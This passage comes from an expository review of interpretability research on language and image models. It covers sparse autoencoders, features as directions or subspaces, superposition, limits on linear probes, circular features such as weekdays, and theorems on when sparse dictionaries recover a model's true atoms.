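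The researchers then built SpaDE, an SAE without these two limits. Each unit has a prototype $w_i$, a point in the space of activation vectors. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes $-\lambda \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2$ for every unit, where $\lambda$ is here a scaling factor, and projects the result onto the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. Units whose prototypes are close to $x$ fire, and the number that fire can vary between inputs. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters.

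SpaDE also had the best single units in two less artificial settings. One was a two-layer transformer trained on a made-up grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The other was the image model DINOv2 with ten classes of photographs, where SpaDE's best units were perfect for a few classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

The clusters show clearly that the predicted failures can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often they happen in large language models, where nobody has a list of the true concepts. The concepts in all four experiments are also mutually exclusive, whereas a sentence can be in French, about law and sarcastic at once. F1 scores one unit at a time, so an SAE that represents a concept well with several units together gets a low score. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues' own summary, goes too far when it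 concludes that a unit will never activate for a concept outside its assumed geometry. In the two-dimensional test, the ReLU units did fire on the difficult cluster, but also on its neighbours.

Changing the architecture can also change what a unit activation and a decoder direction are. SpaDE's unit activations sum to one, so none can exceed one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts SAEs that represent concepts as directions with SAEs that represent them as points. In the first kind, reconstructions lie in a cone, which extends outward without limit. In the second, they lie in the bounded region between the points, and $d_i$ is a point rather than a direction.

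The activation function affects when a unit fires, even if $e_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed. He et al. train their SAEs with TopK, then replace it with a threshold set so that $k$ units fire on average. They do this so that a unit no longer stays off merely because others are stronger. Each unit keeps its encoder vector and decoder direction, but the texts on its dashboard can change, and so can its label.

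## A feature as a direction or a subspace

The unit definition applies only where somebody has trained an SAE, and the units can change when the SAE does. Researchers who want to describe the studied model itself usually say that a feature is a direction in the space of its activation vectors. This is riskier than listing an SAE's units, which are whatever training produced, because the claim that a model represents Arabic script as a direction can be false.

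### Three definitions from 2022

The usual version of the idea that features are directions comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. In all three, a feature is a property of the input, and a direction is how a model represents that property.

Under the first definition, any function of the input is a feature. Elhage and colleagues thought this missed what was special about the properties that neurons respond to. The same properties seem to recur from model to model, and some look more basic than others. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of them, but all four are features under this definition.

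The second definition counts only properties that people can understand, which fits all the examples that motivated the paper. Its drawback is that it excludes any property a model relies on that nobody understands yet. If AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, used a chemical structure unknown to chemists, it would be odd not to call that structure a feature.

Under the third definition, a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in sufficiently capable vision models. A property that today appears only in polysemantic neurons also qualifies if a larger model would have a dedicated neuron for it. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind, though they called it slightly circular and were not strongly attached to it.

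The three definitions differ in how testable they are. Anything counts as a feature under the first. People can test the second using only examples, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Nobody can test the third on the studied model alone, and if a larger network has no neuron dedicated to the property, a still larger one might. There is also some reason to doubt that it would, because the training loss alone does not favor dedicated neurons, however many neurons the model has. In Bricken and colleagues' example with four kinds of input, a model with four neurons predicts perfectly whether each neuron responds to one kind or the four kinds activate four different combinations of neurons.

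### The linear representation hypothesis

Whatever counts as a feature, the linear representation hypothesis concerns how a model stores it. Suppose there are $N$ components, and component $j$ is present on an input in the amount $z_j$, which is zero when the component is absent. The hypothesis is that each component has a fixed direction $v_j$ and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

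$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j\, v_j$$

An SAE's decoder has the same form. But $z_j$ and $v_j$ belong to the studied model and nobody observes them, so the SAE's $f_i(x)$ and $d_i$ are at best estimates of them. The amounts $z_j$ may depend on the text in a complicated way, since only the step from these amounts to $x$ has to be linear.

The formula alone rules out nothing, because every $x$ is a sum of $d$ coordinate directions weighted by its own coordinates. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds three conditions in its version for the image model DINOv2. There must be far more directions than dimensions. Any two directions, scaled to length one, must be nearly perpendicular, with $|v_i \cdot v_j|$ below some small number. At most $k$ of the amounts can be non-zero on any input, with $k$ much smaller than $N$. These conditions make it possible for the hypothesis to be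 false, and Fel and colleagues report signs that it is partly false for DINOv2.

The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from older models of word meaning, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues add an argument from how networks compute. Each layer starts by multiplying its input by weights, so a neuron in the next layer can read a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. If the model stored the feature nonlinearly, reading it would take several layers.

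### Superposition in a toy model

A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues used a small network to show when training leads it to represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

They generate $N$ amounts for each input. Each amount is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses them into a vector $x = \sum_j z_j v_j$ with fewer than $N$ entries and then tries to recover them:

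$$z_j' = \max(0,\; v_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize $\sum_j I_j (z_j - z_j')^2$, where $I_j$ is the importance of component $j$. The researchers know what the components are because they made them.

A network with two dimensions and five input components stores a number of components that depends on how often they are present. When all five are always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and does not store the rest. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four as two pairs, and the two components in each pair point in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 components in five dimensions, and with 80 in 20, behave similarly. A version without the ReLU never stores more components than it has dimensions.

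Two equally important components in one dimension show why. Let each be present with probability $p$. The network can store component 1 and always guess the average for component 2, which gives an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it can store both in superposition, with $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = -1$ and zero biases. If only component 1 is present, $x = z_1$ and the reading for component 2 is $-z_1$, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. Errors arise only when both components are present, so the expected error is $p^2/3$. Superposition has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$ its error is 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing only component 1, while at $p = 1$ the errors are 0.333 and 0.083. Elhage and colleagues also found an abrupt switch between the two solutions in the networks they trained.

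This establishes that superposition happens in small networks with known components. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can have other causes. The success of SAEs does not prove it either, because dictionary learning can recover interpretable parts even where there is no superposition. Showing directly that a model holds more components than dimensions would require a list of its components.

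### Storing a component and reading it back

The argument that a later neuron can pick out a component in one step merges two claims. One is that $x$ is a weighted sum of directions. The other is that a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ gives each amount back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the first linear representation and the second linear accessibility. For accessibility there has to be a probe vector $p_j$ for each component such that

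$$|p_j \cdot x - z_j| < \varepsilon$$

on every input with at most $k$ components present. Substituting the sum for $x$ shows what the probe picks up:

$$p_j \cdot x = z_j\,(p_j \cdot v_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i\,(p_j \cdot v_i)$$

The second term is interference from the other components. It stays small only if $p_j$ is nearly perpendicular to the other components' directions, but those directions need not be perpendicular to one another. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, yet the separate encoder vectors given there recover both amounts exactly.

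Adding $v_2 = (0, 1)$ separates the two claims. Suppose that at most one of the three components is present at a time. A decoder that knows this can always recover the amounts exactly, because the three directions lie on different lines. A linear probe cannot. Since $v_3 = 0.6 v_1 + 0.8 v_2$, any probe satisfies

$$p_1 \cdot v_3 = 0.6\,(p_1 \cdot v_1) + 0.8\,(p_1 \cdot v_2)$$

To read component 1 perfectly, a linear probe would need the three products to be 0, 1 and 0, which is impossible. The closest probe is $p_1 = (0.75, -0.25)$, which is off by 0.25 on each product. So the model represents all three components linearly, but no linear probe reads component 1 accurately.

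Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a model needs under each claim. If any decoder is allowed, a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a sufficient number:

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{N}{k}\right)$$

The decoder looks for the amounts with the smallest L1 sum that would produce $x$. For linear probes Garg and colleagues prove that $d = O(k^2 \log N)$ is enough and that

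$$d = \Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{N}{k}\right)$$

is necessary. Here $O$ means "at most a constant times" and $\Omega$ "at least a constant times", for a fixed error $\varepsilon$. In both cases $N$ can grow exponentially with $d$, which supports the idea of superposition. But doubling the number of components present at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and quadruples them in the second.

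The square comes from the worst case. If the directions are random and each component's probe is its own direction, two components overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$. On the worst input, all $k$ overlaps shift the reading in the same direction, so each must stay below $\varepsilon / k$, and $d$ has to grow with $(k/\varepsilon)^2$. On a typical input, the overlaps partly cancel, and their sum grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. Vompa (2026) uses this in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* to show that about $k \log N$ dimensions are enough for linear reading with high probability.

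The proofs contain explicit constants, so the difference can be put into numbers. For every input, $4k^2 \ln N / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough. For any one set of active components, if the directions are random and there is no other noise, $(2k/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2N/\delta)$ are enough to keep the chance of a failure below $\delta$. With a million components, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the two formulas give:

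| Components present at once | Dimensions enough for every input | Dimensions enough with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 880 | 310 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 100 | 2.2 million | 15,300 |

The guarantee for 2.2 million dimensions is useless, because a million dimensions would be enough to give each component its own. These numbers of dimensions are sufficient, but carefully arranged directions might need fewer. Random directions still produce many false readings at sizes that occur in practice. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 components each present in the amount 1, the interference on an absent component has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Out of a million components, roughly 1,400 absent ones would have readings above 0.5 or below −0.5. If language models do hold that many components, either fewer are present at once, or their directions interfere less than random ones, or the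 models work despite many false readings.

These limits also apply to SAEs. A ReLU unit is a linear probe with a bias and a cutoff, and Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for probes with a bias and an increasing activation function when each component is either present or absent. Vompa infers that a language model could pack components too densely for standard SAEs to read, because a transformer can use its many layers for more elaborate decoding. This ability is not evidence that trained transformers do so, but if they did, the components would be missing from the units of any ReLU SAE, however wide.

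The distinction also bears on whether the encoder vector or the decoder direction is a feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature has one direction for storage and another for reading, and that the two can be almost unrelated. Their construction takes nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_N$, $a$ and $b$, and defines storage directions $v_j = c_j + 3a$ and probes $p_j = c_j + 3b$. Any two storage directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's storage and reading directions have a similarity of only about 0.1, yet the probes work if there are enough dimensions. If all the vectors must have length close to one, storage directions can't be this similar to each other, and a feature's two directions nearly coincide. The median similarity of 0.5 that Nanda measured between encoder vectors and decoder directions is therefore not a sign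 that either is wrong.

The claims also require different evidence. A probe that predicts $z_j$ on new inputs supports the accessibility claim. Adding a multiple of $v_j$ to $x$ supports the representation claim if the output changes as expected. A working probe does not prove that adding $p_j$ will steer the model.

### Olah's correction

The equation for $x$ gives each component a single number, and some properties are hard to represent this way. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and points on a straight line cannot form a cycle.

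In July 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had helped write *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded that its definition of a linear representation had run two ideas together. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah reduces to two conditions. The first is composition as addition: when two features are present, their contributions to $x$ add up. The second is intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more strongly, its contribution gets longer but keeps its direction. A feature that meets both conditions can still have several dimensions:

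$$x = \sum_j s_j\, g_j(\theta_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the intensity of feature $j$, $\theta_j$ is its value, such as which day it is, and $g_j(\theta_j)$ is a point in a small subspace. For a circle, $g(\theta) = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, w$, where $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If $g_j$ is always the same vector, the formula reduces to the one-dimensional hypothesis. The second condition limits the possible shapes because moving outward from zero may change only the intensity, so a change in meaning requires a change in angle.

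Olah considers linearity much more important than the idea that each feature has one dimension. Most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but without linearity researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to interpret a model's weights. The evidence from probes and steering mostly still holds if some features have several dimensions, because someone who looks for "Tuesday" alone is looking for one point on the circle of weekdays, and that point has a direction.

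Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can nearly recover the intensity, but was unsure how to state it. On a smooth curve, neighboring points have nearly parallel directions, so a probe for one value also responds to nearby values. The capacity bounds for separate components do not directly apply to such a curve.

### A test for irreducible features

Any two directions span a plane, so calling a plane a two-dimensional feature says little unless something prevents it from being two one-dimensional features. Olah was responding to Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who propose a test for this. They define a feature as a function $g$ from some set of inputs to a list of numbers. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways:

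- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. Dog breeds might be an example, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it. Irreducibility depends on how the feature's values are distributed over inputs, whereas Joshi and colleagues use "subspace" when discussing causes of behavior.

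Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly they hold. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where zero means independence. The mixture index looks for a line near which as many points as possible lie:

$$M_\varepsilon(g) = \max_{q,\,c}\; \mathbb{P}\!\left(|q \cdot g + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(q \cdot g + c)^2]}\right)$$

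The mixture index, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

If seven equally common weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, then under any rotation their two coordinates share at least 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day, so the coordinates are far from independent. A narrow band can contain at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 0.29, compared with about 0.22 for a continuous circle. By both measures, the weekdays look like a single two-dimensional feature.

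Four equally common seasons would give a different result. They form the corners of a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees makes its two coordinates independent. One coordinate separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other separates winter and spring from summer and autumn. The separability index is zero, so the seasons count as two one-dimensional features, even though they form a cycle as the weekdays do. Whether a feature is irreducible can therefore depend on how many values it has and how common each one is.

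### The circle of weekdays

To find such features without knowing where to look, Engels and colleagues group SAE units whose decoder directions are similar. They then reconstruct each activation vector from one group at a time and plot the results in two dimensions. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, three of the groups show the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. These three groups rank 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two indices. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, the directions in which the points vary most after the first. The first component measures intensity and widens or narrows the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, as expected if intensity scales the feature.

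A model may not use a shape found in the data, so Engels and colleagues looked for a task that would use it. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8, which is about as many as guessing would get. GPT-2 has the circle, but it doesn't visibly help with this task.

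For the two models that could do the task, the researchers changed the day on the circle and left the prompt alone. They numbered the days and gave day $\alpha$ the position

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

They then fitted a linear probe to predict these positions from the activation vectors at the day's token. To replace Monday with Thursday in "Two days from Monday is", they changed the activation vector so that the probe's output moved from Monday's point to Thursday's, and set the rest of the vector to its average over the prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

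In early layers, this intervention shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually did better than replacing the top five principal components, even though the circle lies within them. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability) to an average of 2.58 above the old answer's. Using the plane found from the SAE units instead gave a lead of 2.01. At layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect. This suggests that the SAE plane is more stable across layers than the fitted probe.

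The experiment shows that the circle alone can carry the day of the week through the model's calculation. It does not show that the model normally uses only the circle, because the researchers averaged away the rest of the vector to keep other copies of the information from interfering. Engels and colleagues also say they are unsure why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. Few may exist, most may have more than two dimensions, or the grouping method may miss them.

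### What an SAE does to a circle

Each unit in an SAE has a single direction, and its activation cannot be negative. An SAE therefore needs two units to represent a line through $b_{\text{dec}}$, one for each side. Fel and colleagues found such opposed pairs in their SAE for DINOv2. A circle centered on $b_{\text{dec}}$ needs at least three units, because two directions with non-negative weights cover only a wedge of the plane.

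Sparsity increases the number of units. Four units along $u$, $-u$, $w$ and $-w$ can reconstruct every point of a circle with radius one, but nearly every point needs two of them, and their activations sum to 1.27 on average. Seven units that each point at one day of the week reconstruct the seven days exactly, with one active unit per day and an activation of 1. Both L0 and L1 therefore favor the seven units. These would be correctly labeled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, but no dashboard would show that the days form a circle.

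Bhalla, Fel and colleagues study such outcomes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. By "manifold" they mean, loosely, a smooth low-dimensional shape such as a curve or a surface. An SAE captures a manifold if a small fixed group of units $G$ reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

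Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, with different units covering different stretches of it. The paper calls this shattering if the stretches barely overlap, and the seven weekday units are a clear example. It calls it dilution if many redundant units overlap.

The first test used synthetic data made by embedding 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions and adding them together a few at a time. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best when $k$ was near 4. The shapes shattered at smaller $k$ and became diluted at larger $k$. So the same circle can look like a compact group of units or like many overlapping ones, depending on the researcher's choice of $k$.

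Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with $k$ or its equivalent between 64 and 256, and examined those that explained over 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructions of shapes with only a few dimensions kept improving as they added units well beyond the number of dimensions. On the manifold for years, some units respond to the last digit and fire once every ten years, while others respond to the decade. On the manifold for weekdays, individual units specialize in single days, and the boundaries between them have the shapes expected from each architecture's geometry.

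This makes it hard to find a circle by starting from the units. Engels and colleagues grouped units by the similarity of their decoder directions, but units that cover distant parts of a circle point in different directions, and those that span its plane may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether two units belong together, using three units each for colors, weekdays and temperature. Measures of which units fire together, or avoid firing together, separated the three shapes well, while similarity of decoder directions did not. The test used only nine units, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround because many units respond to a mixture of things. Still, when they applied their method to a whole SAE, it recovered temperature, colors and political bias, along with a shape they had not looked for, which tracks how imprecise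 a scientific measurement is.

They also argue that the geometry explains some known failures of SAEs. If a unit covers one patch of a curve, steering with it pushes $x$ off the curve instead of along it. If many tilings of a curve are equally good, separately trained SAEs may find different ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them against alternatives.

### One circle or seven directions

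Olah grants that any multidimensional feature can probably be rewritten as a collection of one-dimensional features. Seven directions, one for each day of the week and with only one active at a time, would produce the circle of points that Engels and colleagues found. The directions could lie in a plane because keeping neighboring days close together is useful to the model. On this reading, the one-dimensional features are the right units, and the circle is how they are arranged.

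Olah suggests using continuity to decide whether the circle of weekdays is one feature. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday by a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle looks like one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early" moved each day's representation toward the day before, and "very late" moved it toward the day after. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activation vectors step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's next-token probabilities changed smoothly.

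Neither result rules out seven directions. If a late Wednesday activates the Wednesday direction and, more weakly, the Thursday direction, the sum also lies between them. A mixture of half of each has a length of 0.90 instead of 1, so it falls slightly inside the circle. But if length stands for intensity, a point on the circle would also move there at a lower intensity, so the geometry cannot distinguish the two accounts.

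Fel and colleagues give a more general reason for caution about smooth shapes. In DINOv2, the activation vectors for the patches of one image form a smooth, connected set, even after the removal of information about position. They propose that each vector is a sum of several weighted averages:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} \sum_{j \in g} w_j\, a_j, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_{j \in g} w_j = 1$$

The $a_j$ are fixed landmarks grouped into categories such as animals, colors and textures. $S$ is the small set of groups in use. A patch showing a brown rabbit would be near "rabbit" among the animals and near "brown" among the colors. An attention head computes this kind of weighted average, and the outputs of several heads are added together. The resulting space looks continuous, although it comes from mixing a finite set of points.

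This proposal still combines concepts by addition, but it no longer represents a concept's intensity by scaling, because the weights in each group must sum to one. A concept is then a bounded region around a landmark, and moving $x$ far enough in one direction takes it out of the region. The evidence is preliminary. Using only weighted averages of ten landmarks per image, one method reconstructed patches as well as the SAE did. Fel and colleagues describe this result as compatible with their hypothesis, not as proof. It may not extend to language models, because DINOv2's training compares images with a large set of prototypes, which favors landmarks.

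Interventions could distinguish the accounts better than geometry does, provided the intermediate points have their own meaning. Suppose a researcher moves $x$ from red to yellow. If the model's output passes through "orange", the halfway point is more than a weak red plus a weak yellow, and an account with separate directions has to add one for orange. If the output only changes from mostly "red" to mostly "yellow", two directions are enough. Weekdays are a poor test because no day lies between Wednesday and Thursday, and a model that can only answer with one of seven names will switch from one to the next under either account. Continuous quantities such as temperature are better. Temperature has no natural set of values comparable to the seven days, so anyone describing it with one-dimensional features has to choose how many to use.

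## A feature as an atom of a sparse description

A stricter definition holds that every activation vector of a model is a sum of a few components from one fixed list, and that the features are the components on that list, which Peng and colleagues call atoms. The list determines how many directions there are, so researchers don't choose the number. Under this definition, an SAE unit is an estimate of an atom, and the estimate can be wrong.

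The definition is realist, since the atoms are supposed to exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE. This raises the question of identifiability, or whether data could single out one dictionary as the right one. In the two-dimensional example, the vector (1.2, 1.6) had more than one exact code. If whole collections of activation vectors similarly fit more than one dictionary equally well, "the atoms of this model" doesn't refer to one particular set.

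### When a vector has only one code

Peng and colleagues define a dictionary as $m$ directions of length one, together with a rule that gives each input a code with no negative entries and at most $k$ non-zero ones. They call $k$ the description length. Let $D$ be the table whose columns are the directions, so that $Df$ is the sum of the $f_i d_i$. The directions must also meet a lower restricted isometry condition, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

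$$\lVert Dc \rVert_2 \geq \gamma\, \lVert c \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } c \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

This condition means that no combination of up to $2k$ directions comes close to cancelling out. The number is $2k$ because two codes that each have at most $k$ non-zero entries can differ in at most $2k$ entries. If two such codes gave the same vector, their difference would give zero, and the condition would then force the codes to be identical. So a vector has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active units.

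The directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ meet the condition for $k = 1$, with $\gamma$ about 0.45, but fail it for $k = 2$, because $0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2 - d_3 = 0$. Codes with one active unit are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, which is why $(1, 1)$ had two equally good codes. An older rule uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the rule as follows: codes with $k$ active units are unique if the spark exceeds $2k$. Here the spark is 3, so the rule also guarantees uniqueness for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. In $d$ dimensions the spark is at most $d + 1$, so the rule can't guarantee uniqueness for codes with more than $d/2$ active units.

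The theory has one postulate, which adds the isometry condition to the linear representation hypothesis. Under this postulate, every $x$ is exactly the sum of the $z_j v_j$ over $N$ atoms, at most $K$ of the amounts $z_j$ are non-zero on any input, and the directions $v_j$ meet the isometry condition for $k = K$. Peng and colleagues examine what would follow from the postulate and don't claim to prove it.

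### Theorem 1

The atoms also have to occur in enough combinations. For any $K$ atoms, each input where no other atom is active gives a vector of $K$ amounts. The full set of atoms is $K$-rich if, for every choice of $K$ atoms, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces together contain all these vectors. For $K = 2$, this means every pair of atoms must occur in infinitely many different ratios.

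Theorem 1 says that if the atoms are $K$-rich, any efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation vector exactly is the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. A dictionary with $m$ directions and description length $k$ counts as efficient if any one of these conditions holds:

- $m = N$ and $k = K$;
- $k < K$;
- $m < N$ and $k < 2K$.

The atomic dictionary meets only the first condition, so no exact dictionary can meet the other two. An exact dictionary can't have a description length below $K$, and one with fewer than $N$ directions has a description length of at least $2K$.

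Suppose a model's activation vectors only ever point along $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(0.6, 0.8)$. Three atoms describe them with one active at a time. A dictionary with only $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ also reproduces every vector, but it needs two active units for those along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Unlike the single vector $(1.2, 1.6)$, the whole collection is evidence for three atoms, because two components that varied freely would also produce vectors in directions between these three, and the collection has none. But a model that stored two components and only ever combined them in the ratio 3 to 4 would produce the same collection, and only the richness assumption rules that model out.

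The proof uses the fact that a rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of $k$ directions. Every combination of a given $K$ atoms must lie in the span of one of these sets. If each span contained only a lower-dimensional slice of the combinations, finitely many slices would cover them all, which richness rules out. So one set must span all the combinations of those $K$ atoms. Since the atoms are linearly independent, $k$ must be at least $K$.

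If $k = K$ and $m = N$, each set of $K$ atoms spans the same space as one set of $K$ rival directions. Two sets of atoms that share only atom $i$ have spans that meet only along $v_i$. The matching rival spans must meet along a single rival direction, so that direction is $v_i$.

The case of a smaller rival with $k < 2K$ is harder. Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival directions needed to build it. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is linked to at least as many directions as it has atoms, because the atoms are independent. Any group of up to $K$ atoms is linked to at most $2K - 1$ directions. Suppose some larger group had fewer directions than atoms. In the smallest such group, $2K + 1$ atoms can be joined into a tree in which each of the $2K$ branches is a different direction shared by the two atoms it joins. The atoms of any tree can be split into two sets so that every branch joins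 an atom in one set to an atom in the other. The smaller set has at most $K$ atoms but is linked to all $2K$ directions, which contradicts the limit of $2K - 1$. So every group has at least as many directions as atoms. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atom can then be paired with a different direction, so $m$ cannot be less than $N$.

Doubling is the worst case. For almost every arrangement of the atoms' directions, a rival with $m$ directions, where $m$ exceeds $d$, needs

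$$k \geq 1 + (d - 1)\,\frac{N - m}{N}$$

With 3,072 dimensions, an alternative set with 10% fewer directions than there are atoms would need a description length of at least 309. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves and used AI to prove the final statements, which they verified in the proof checker Lean.

### What a smaller SAE recovers

Theorem 1 concerns exact descriptions, but no existing SAE reconstructs a language model exactly. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers an SAE that has fewer units than there are atoms and is trained on a particular distribution of text. It assumes that the SAE's dictionary has description length $K$ and meets the isometry condition, and that its average squared error is within a constant factor $C_0$ of the best achievable by any such dictionary of the same width.

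The distribution must be regular. This means that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input, and their amounts lie between 0 and 1 with a joint density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere. It also means that when one atom is present, any other atom is absent with at least a fixed probability $\rho$. Without this last condition, two atoms could always occur together, and no method could tell them apart.

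Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. The tail mass is the average number of active atoms per input that are not among the $m$ most common:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{N} p_j$$

For every $\eta$ below 1 there is a constant $C$, which doesn't depend on $m$ or $N$, such that the SAE recovers every atom with

$$p_i \geq C\, T(m)$$

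An atom $v_i$ is recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity above $\eta$ with it and some unit's activity predicts whether the atom is present with an F1 above $\eta$. A unit counts as active when its activation exceeds a suitable threshold.

An SAE could keep only the $m$ most common atoms, which would limit its average squared error to $K\,T(m)$. A near-optimal SAE therefore has an error of at most $C_0 K\,T(m)$, so it can't get a much more common atom wrong on most of the inputs where that atom appears. The proof shows that when an SAE reconstructs a combination of atoms well, some set of its directions has nearly the same span as those atoms. The proof then isolates one atom by intersecting the spans of the combinations that contain it. Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a small vocabulary. Somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent a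 word for the pair, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own.

If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, the tail mass is proportional to about $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \geq \frac{C}{m}, \quad \text{or} \quad i \leq \sqrt{m/C}$$

The guaranteed number of atoms grows as the square root of the width $m$, so quadrupling the width doubles the number. If $C$ were 1, an SAE with 4,096 units would be guaranteed to recover 64 atoms, and one with 131,072 units 362 atoms, or 0.3% of its width. For a general exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the number grows as $m^{1 - 1/\alpha}$.

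The actual constant is far worse. With $K = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the proof gives a $C$ above $10^{200}$, so an SAE that leaves out even one atom of practical importance would not meet the condition. The theorem shows that common atoms must emerge once the tail is small enough, but we can't use it to work out how wide an SAE has to be.

Peng and colleagues think the bound is loose because it covers every dictionary with a low enough error and uses nothing about the structure of the best ones. They simulated data with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the bound guarantees.

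### Parents and children

A text about jazz is also about music. If jazz and music are both atoms, jazz never occurs without music, so the distribution isn't regular and violates richness.

Theorem 3 handles a simple hierarchy. The atoms form families, each with one parent and two children. Every input activates exactly $L$ families, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child, so $K = 2L$. Either child must have at least a fixed chance of being the one chosen. With $p_i$ now the prevalence of family $i$ and $T$ the tail mass over families, the SAE recovers all three members of a family if

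$$p_i \geq C\, T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

The width is divided by three because each family takes three units. Here "recovers" refers only to when the atoms fire. The theorem does not promise their directions, for a reason that one identity makes clear. If atom $j$ is a child of atom $i$, then for any number $\lambda$

$$z_i v_i + z_j v_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\, v_i + z_j\, (v_j - \lambda v_i)$$

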